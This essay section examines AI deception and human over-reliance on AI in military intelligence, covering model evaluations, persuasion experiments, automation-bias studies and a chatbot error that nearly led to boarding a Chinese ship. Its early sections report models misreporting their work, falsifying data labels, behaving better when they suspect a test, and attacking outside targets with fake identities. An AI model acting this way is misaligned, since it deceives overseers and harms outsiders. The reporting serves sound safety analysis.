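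One way to tell deception from error is to give an AI system the same evidence but change what depends on its answer. A system that is only mistaken should make much the same errors either way, while a deceptive one should change its answer when misleading people no longer helps it.

### What OpenAI reports about its models

OpenAI says it pays special attention to deception of users because a model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise and may have a wider tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. OpenAI's tests therefore focus mostly on what a model reports about its own work.

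One test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports from a model, such as claiming to have checked something it never checked. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Another test gives the model a question that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products.

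If an AI system tells a military analyst that it has compared the compound with last month's images when it could not open the archive, the analyst may not make the comparison himself. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and its monitoring software flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Such misbehaviour often involves overstating confidence or exaggerating success.

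Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, came closer to making the comparison described above. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with instructions explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the earlier rate, about 34 of these runs would have contained false labels, but none did. Random mislabelling therefore seems an unlikely explanation, although the warning may have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

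Behaviour this rare is easy to miss. If it occurs at a rate of 17 in 10,000, testers who ran the task 100 times would have had about a 16% chance of seeing it even once. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real work. Apollo had three days for its testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

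The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra deceived outsiders in a simulation. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, including by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this suspicion influenced Astra's behavior.

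Astra did better than Sol on most of these measures, but the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on how it told users about its work.

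Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain said the model had done worse in two safety evaluations. The report did not name the evaluations, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate the cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The episode shows that a developer can detect deceptive behaviour and act on it. It also shows that newer models are not always more honest, which matters to a department that wants new models in service within 30 days of release.

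There is no public case of an AI system deliberately deceiving a military command. Investigators might struggle to recognise one, because a false report that served a system's aim would look much like an ordinary mistake, but that difficulty is not evidence that hidden cases exist. The test results mostly concern models misreporting their own work, which is a much smaller task than misleading a commander about an enemy for weeks while other sources contradict the story.

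### How persuasive AI can be

A deceptive system would do little harm if people did not believe it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how well AI changes people's minds. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader and did not say which it was. For comparison, some participants had a neutral chat with an AI on a non-political topic.

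Ordinary people recruited online moved participants 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI moved them 8.2 points more than those people did. The researchers then recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI did. Practising against the AI with a coaching tool did not significantly improve their results.

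Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among the 13 groups compared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier large experiments also found that supplying many facts mattered more than tailoring a message to the reader,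 though studies of tailoring have had conflicting results. A system might therefore sway a commander without knowing anything about her character.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. A staff officer with ten minutes to assess a screen full of specific, confident claims may have the same difficulty. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinion, but a commander could act on a false belief before it fades.

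Persuading volunteers still differs greatly from misleading a military staff. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments do not test whether a system would do so unasked. The participants gave opinions on public policy and had no responsibility for the outcome. An analyst who wants to know what is under the netting knows the subject and can consult another sensor, a colleague or a pilot's report. Knowledge seemed to help somewhat in the experiments, where AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed.

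Those other sources protect a staff only if they are independent of the system that misleads it. As with correlated error, tools built on one model could all have the same distortion.

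## Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

A false report from an AI system does no harm until somebody accepts it. Even trained people accept such reports. One analyst did so when a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Careful people do this as well as lazy ones, because accepting a machine's answer is quick and easy to defend afterwards, and the answer is usually right. They may do it more readily as the machine improves.

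### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's answers takes effort. Suppose software gives an analyst 40 possible vehicle parks in a morning, and he needs 20 minutes to review the images and intercepts behind each one. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours. If the software is right about 38, nearly all that work would only confirm its answers, so he checks a few and accepts the rest.

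In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) distinguish two ways of handing work to a machine. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates a task but keeps judging the result, like an engineer who uses a calculator and notices that the answer has too many zeros. In what they call cognitive surrender, the person adopts the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. As long as the machine is right, an observer could not easily tell the two apart.

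A record of success makes checking seem pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who checks 20 items a day will find about one error a day if the software is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong once in 1,000 items, he will go about 50 working days between errors and may well stop checking before the next one.

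More accurate software can still be the better choice, even if analysts catch a smaller share of its errors. If a program errs on 10% of items and analysts catch four-fifths of the errors, 2% of items get through wrong. If a more accurate program errs on 1% and they catch only a fifth, 0.8% do. But analysts are then unlikely to catch the errors the program does make, and an enemy may have planted one of them.

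Knowing a machine's limits does not always stop people from trusting it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls, and admitted in the same message that this was not a recommended use.

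People also defer to a machine that appears more expert than they are. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. The system did not use AI, but people who trusted its figures had to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had started stealing, which was surely less likely than a software fault. A language model can look even more expert, because its explanations are as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right.

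People may accept a machine's answer because they expect less blame for following it than for overruling it. An analyst who wrongly accepts the software's warning can point to the software, the company that made it and his unit's procedures, while one who wrongly rejects it must explain himself alone. There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. In their study of accidents, Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when an automated car crashes, but they also describe a strong American habit of blaming drivers. No participant in the experiments below risked their career by overruling a machine.

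Finally, people who rely on a machine for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. In 2009, ice on an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall, despite the computer's warnings. Many other alerts confused them, but the crash also raised concern that automation had weakened pilots' skills.

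Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which pointed to a similar loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and then worked without it. An analyst who has spent a year approving a machine's labels may also no longer notice that a vehicle labeled "launcher" has the wheels of a delivery truck.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Researchers call it an error of commission when a person acts on a machine's wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. A commander who strikes aid trucks because the software labelled them launchers makes an error of commission. A commander who wrongly assumes that a group of sheds is empty because no warning appeared on the screen makes an error of omission.

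The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, shows how an omission can happen. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, so it gave no warning. The driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not see the trailer either.

Errors of omission are harder to study because participants receive no bad advice to accept or reject. A researcher would have to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts working without software notice signs of families in the sheds, but only 35 of 100 notice them when software has scanned the same images and flagged nothing. The difference of 25 would be the number of detections lost because the software flagged nothing. The three sets of experiments described below all measured how participants responded to advice, so none tested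 errors of omission.

### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance by having people answer alone, showing them the machine's advice and letting them change their answers. This is better than counting how often people agree with the machine, because they should agree when it is right. Suppose 200 analysts each look at a photograph and decide whether the vehicle in it is a launcher. Working alone, 70% are right. The researchers then give wrong advice to a random half of the analysts and right advice to the rest.

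| Advice | First answer | Analysts | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |

Of the 70 analysts who began with the right answer and received wrong advice, 14 switched, so the rate of automation bias is 20%. Of the 30 who began with the wrong answer and received right advice, 12 kept their answer, so the rate of algorithm aversion is 40%. The other 100 already agreed with the advice, so their final answers are weak evidence of how much they trust it.

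Dividing the same 14 analysts by all 200 gives 7%, which sounds much more reassuring but describes the same behaviour. Switching is not a mistake in itself, because an analyst who can only guess what is in the photograph should take advice from any source that does better than a coin toss.

### From nine countries to West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail and wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

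In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with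 perfect practice scores.

These rates combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they measure openness to advice more than error. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so had good reason to welcome help. The most knowledgeable participants may have switched less often because their trust was well calibrated, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, or simply because they were harder to persuade.

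In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22.

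The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the young civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both totals include rounds when the advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

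The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The civilians switched about equally often whichever description they read. Cadets were more doubtful about AI in general. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

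Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less. The researchers adjusted for skill, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of it, and they did not adjust for nationality in that analysis.

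The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. They are right about that, but attitudes to AI advice may well have changed as chatbots spread. Since the cadets' rate is based on only 20 wrong switches, and one of the three researchers works at West Point, it would be valuable for an outside team to repeat the study with other soldiers.

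### When people can ask a chatbot first

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, but someone with a chatbot at hand may ask it before thinking the problem through. Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied this situation in three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people in all. Participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people are asked how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

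Participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without an assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the assistant also raised average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

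The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often the assistant led people astray, because some of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because the study randomly assigned who had an assistant and which of its answers were wrong. On average, people with an assistant did worse than people without one, even though they were free to ignore it.

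The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds per question. On a question without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Among those who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on questions it got wrong fell from 20.4% without the limit to 12.1% with it. Part of that drop may come from unfinished answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

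Time pressure seems to have hurt people mainly by making it harder to find the right answer themselves. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, people who had consulted an assistant that was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases. Under time pressure, that share was only 6.2%, while the share who rejected its answer but still got the question wrong rose to 13.8%. An officer in a hurry may likewise distrust a report but have no time to find a better one.

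The pooled analysis also suggested that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to successful rejection. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 3% increase in the odds to an almost tenfold increase.

In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also became slightly more willing to follow it when it was right, so they had not just become more suspicious of it. Still, they followed most of the wrong answers. Because the researchers combined rewards with feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Immediate feedback may also be unavailable to an analyst who proposes a target,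 since he may wait months to learn whether he was right, or never find out.

Shaw and Nave interpret their results as evidence that AI has become a third system of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their claim that this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The results don't require a theory this broad, because the experiments included no confident human adviser for comparison, and people might have followed a well-spoken colleague just as readily. The researchers also caution that they used one type of puzzle in a single session, under controlled conditions.

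### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces can teach their people to trust a machine or to doubt it. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that use radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, then guide interceptors towards them. Both can fire without human input while an operator supervises. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two because the technology is similar but the Army and Navy use it differently.

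Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system misclassified two coalition aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and Patriot units shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a human in the loop approved engaging a wrongly identified target. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy.

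The Navy left more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones might be faulty.

Yet the Navy had already made a far deadlier error in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

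A handful of accidents in different wars cannot show which service had the safer practice, and the 1991 manual may not match what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. But the Patriot cases show that a person's approval adds little protection when the organisation has trained that person to act fast and trust the system.

### The cost of distrust

The Vincennes may be a case of algorithm aversion, but the accounts differ. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected Aegis's correct output. The earlier study of accidents suggests that the crew did not absorb the information. If that is right, stress contributed more to their mistake than distrust did, and teaching them to trust Aegis more might not have saved the airliner.

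Aversion can cause more mistakes than automation bias. Suppose the analysts in the earlier example judge 1,000 photographs with software that is right 90% of the time, and they change their answers at the same rates. They will make 14 errors by following wrong advice and 108 by rejecting right advice. In another 30 cases, the analysts and the software will both be wrong from the start. The analysts will be right 84.8% of the time, which is better than the 70% they managed alone but worse than the 90% they would reach by always following the software.

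That calculation gives all errors equal weight, but in war their consequences differ. An analyst who wrongly accepts the software's answer may lead a commander to attack aid trucks, while one who wrongly rejects it may leave a real launcher free to fire on a town. Training analysts only to be suspicious would reduce the first error and increase the second.

Distrust may do the most harm when time is short. In the Wharton experiment with the 30-second limit, when the assistant was accurate, people who used it at least twice got 71.3% of the questions right, compared with 34.0% for those who used it once or not at all. Participants chose how much to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but an accurate assistant did help people who had little time to reason.

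How common aversion is among soldiers remains uncertain. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. But if the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 rounds counted as rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More likely, many of these cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

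A single visible error can also make people averse to using software, as with the officer who saw it mistake a tractor for a tank. Shaw and Nave cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err.

### Senior commanders in a crisis

None of these participants was in a position like that of a general or president deciding whether to strike. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. That is a reasonable defence of their experiment, but it also limits what the results can predict about those officials.

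The cadets were about 22 and had not commanded anyone in war. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers, who might be more or less prone to these errors. A general may have learned from decades of bad intelligence to question a confident report. But a general who has had a few briefings on AI and used a chatbot a little may also have just enough experience to be in the group that switched most readily in the nine-country survey.

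A crisis could also make commanders either more or less likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so a president might be less willing to accept an AI's warning of attack. But with only minutes to decide, she would have little chance to test the warning, and the Wharton participants found the right answer less often when rushed. It is unclear from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

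The participants also knew when their advice came from a machine, whereas a commander may not know that AI contributed to a report signed by people she trusts. Her staff may also have orders to rely on the system, so their scepticism would make little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments on teams could test the effect of such orders. To resemble a commander's situation, an experiment would have to introduce the machine's error several ranks below her and let her staff report it to her as fact.

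## How a chatbot's error became an intelligence report

Something close to that experiment happened by accident in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, an analyst sent out the finding as an ordinary intelligence report, and troops prepared to board the ship. Almost everything public about the incident comes from Lillis and Cohen's CNN story of 18 September, which relies on four unnamed sources.

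### From the manifest to the boarding party

According to Hindustan Times, which follows CNN's account closely, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods aboard. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined publicly available, or open-source, intelligence with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

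The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report circulated across the US military and immediately caused alarm. The US government had vowed to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a shipment of nuclear components to the Middle East was what officers would have feared, which may help explain why they accepted the report.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third person said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and learned that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, so they called off the boarding.

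Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) points out that people asked the question, sent the report and stopped the operation, so keeping a human in the loop formally worked. But by then the error had got so far that the earlier checks offer little reassurance.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its use of secret intercepts suggests that it ran on a classified network, although the analyst may have pasted them in. The distinction may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Knowing the model and its version would be more useful, since some models make far more mistakes than others.

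The true cargo is also unknown, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item or misread a product code. It may also have read a line such as "vacuum pumps" correctly but wrongly concluded that the pumps were for enriching uranium, when food-packaging plants use them too. An analyst could catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but might need an engineer to judge what the pumps were for.

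Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst might have accepted its answer without looking at the manifest, or might already have suspected the ship and asked the chatbot for evidence against it. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

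How lucky officials were depends mostly on how they caught the error. If procedure requires someone to re-examine the evidence before any boarding, that check would probably catch a similar error next time, but if officials caught this one only because an officer happened to be curious, a similar report might lead troops to board a ship. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* states that officials reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies. This account is plausible, but it is more specific than CNN's phrase "dug deeper" and doesn't explain what prompted the review.

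The claim that the report "almost started a war" is the judgment of one unnamed source. War would have required the boarding to go ahead, the crew or the Chinese government to respond with force, and both countries to keep escalating. The boarding party would presumably have found no nuclear components, which would have given Washington a reason to back down, although people might already have died. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake merely a misuse of resources because officials caught it in time. The public evidence doesn't show how large the risk of war was, but even a small chance of war between two nuclear powers is a very serious consequence of a mistake about cargo.

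The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP news agency report, says that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a similar request. Their lack of response does not confirm the story, but none of them has publicly denied it.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an investigation. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They want inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, to have unrestricted access to the case and to look for other serious, undisclosed failures. No public reply or inquiry appears to have followed.

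The senators cited "a public report" of the incident and wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter may not be independent confirmation, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. They also wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false intelligence, whereas Hindustan Times says only that the reporting on the manifest came from there, so it is unclear which headquarters issued the report.

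CNN's basic account is probably right, because four people described the episode and the details are specific. The more dramatic details have less support, and some come from only one or two of the four.

### How a report hides its origins

Chip.pl calls what happened to the chatbot's answer a kind of "authority laundering". Someone who reads an answer in a chatbot's window knows where it came from and can be suitably cautious, but the next person receives a standard intelligence report that has passed through an analyst and arrived by the normal channel. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* similarly says that military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable.

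Before language models, a trained person had to write an intelligence report, and it was hard to do so without reading the sources, so a finished report suggested that somebody had at least looked at the evidence. AI can now produce the same headings and careful phrases in seconds, whether or not anyone has opened the manifest, but readers may go on trusting the format as before.

Chip.pl may be too optimistic about people who use a chatbot directly. Shaw and Nave's participants knew they were consulting an AI and still followed most of its wrong answers. Knowing that a claim came from a chatbot gives readers a reason to check it, but they may not do so.

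According to Știrile ProTV, older intelligence officials, including some who broadly support AI, told CNN that the technology has put pressure on analysts to produce and send out intelligence faster. Several sources thought that young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are the impressions of a few insiders and are not backed by figures.

The source of a claim can be lost even if nobody who passes it on lies. The wording below is invented because neither the manifest nor the intelligence report is public.

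| Document | Wording | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "Vacuum pumps, 12 units" | What the buyer wants them for |
| Chatbot's answer | "These pumps are consistent with uranium enrichment" | How many ordinary factories buy the same pumps |
| Intelligence report | "Signals and open-source intelligence indicate enrichment components aboard" | That the conclusion came from a chatbot |
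| Commander's briefing | "Ship carrying nuclear weapons components" | That the claim is a conclusion at all |

The manifest records what a shipper declared. The chatbot infers something the manifest does not state. The intelligence report then credits that inference to the intercepts and public material because the chatbot used them. But the intercepts might concern only the ship's route, and the public material only the ship's owner. An officer who reads "signals intelligence indicates" may imagine that somebody overheard a conversation about nuclear parts. By the time the commander hears the claim, she can't tell whether a chatbot inferred it or an inspector saw the parts in the hold.

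Rewriting tends to remove caveats and keep claims. If each writer has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat will survive three rewrites only about half the time. Later writers can't restore a caveat they never saw, so it stays lost unless someone goes back to the source.

The story also changed as the press repeated it. CNN reported that US forces prepared to intercept and board a ship carrying suspected weapons components. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described a plan to "attack" the ship. TechRadar wrote of an "invasion" of the vessel by the "US Army", and its headline mentioned "nuclear arms on board". The Maritime Executive added that the ship continued on its commercial voyage, which is likely but does not appear in the passages of CNN's story that Slashdot quotes.

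Other changes made the evidence look stronger. In CNN's story, the same source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". TechRadar credited the second remark to "another source", which made one source look like two. CNN's story was also the basis for a claim that such errors had happened before, which Știrile ProTV attributes to one source and The Maritime Executive to "CNN's sources". Journalists made these changes even though anyone could look up the original story, but an officer who receives a secret report may have no access to the material behind it.

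Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that human analysts lost track of where their information came from even before AI. But a chatbot rewrites that information one more time.

### When two reports count as one

A cautious commander who receives an alarming report will often want a second one. After the CNN story, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional discipline of checking information against multiple sources in comments to the state newspaper Global Times (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). This advice is sound only if the sources are independent, because agreement between dependent sources is false corroboration.

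Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a region and 100 of them, or 1%, carry nuclear components. Intelligence reports flag half of the ships that carry components and 5% of the ships that don't, so a ship carrying components is ten times more likely to be flagged. The reports will flag 50 ships that carry components and 495 that don't. The chance that a flagged ship carries components is therefore 50 in 545, or about 9%.

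Suppose a second team examines the flagged ships using its own evidence and methods, and its reports are equally reliable. It will flag about 25 of the 50 guilty ships and 25 of the 495 innocent ones. A ship that both teams flag is therefore about as likely to be guilty as innocent. But if the second team rewrites the first team's reports, it will flag the same 545 ships, and the chance that a flagged ship is guilty stays at about 9%.

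| Reports on the ship | Guilty ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Two independent reports | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| A report and a rewritten copy | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Two reports that share a model | 40 | 198 | 17% |

Multiplying the odds, as in the example of the black pickup, gives the same results. One report turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 99, and an independent second report turns them into 100 to 99. The multiplier for any later report is how many times more likely it is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, given the reports that already exist. A copy is equally likely to appear whether or not the claim is true, so its multiplier is 1. Even ten copies of the first report would leave the chance that the claim is true at 9%, whereas a third independent report would raise it to about 91%.

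A commander who thinks there is a 9% chance that a ship carries nuclear components might have it watched or ask a port to inspect it. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she may send a boarding party.

Two reports may not be independent even if neither copies the other's text. The teams behind them may have relied on the same manifest or intercepted call. A headquarters may also enter another unit's conclusion in a database and later find it there when looking for confirmation. Nobody has reported that either happened in the Chinese ship case, where a single report seems to have been enough to start preparations.

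A single report can also seem to corroborate itself. If neither the signals nor the open-source intelligence shows what is in the hold, and the chatbot supplied the link between them, the report's claim about the cargo rests on a single inference by the chatbot. Citing "signals and open-source intelligence" still makes it sound as if two kinds of evidence agree.

Separate evidence can be less useful when agencies analyze it with the same AI model. Suppose two agencies have different photographs of a ship's cargo, but both use a model that tends to mistake ordinary pumps for enrichment equipment. The last row of the table assumes that, once the first agency has flagged a ship, the second will also flag it 80% of the time if it is guilty and 40% of the time if it is innocent. The second flag then raises the chance of guilt only from 9% to 17%. The agencies' errors could overlap more or less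 than this, depending on the model, the task and how different the photographs are.

An essay that HeadTopics summarises calls this danger "synthetic consensus". The essay predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. Their assessments could then agree and look like strong corroboration, even though they derive from the same material. The essay does not measure how often the agencies' tools make the same mistakes.

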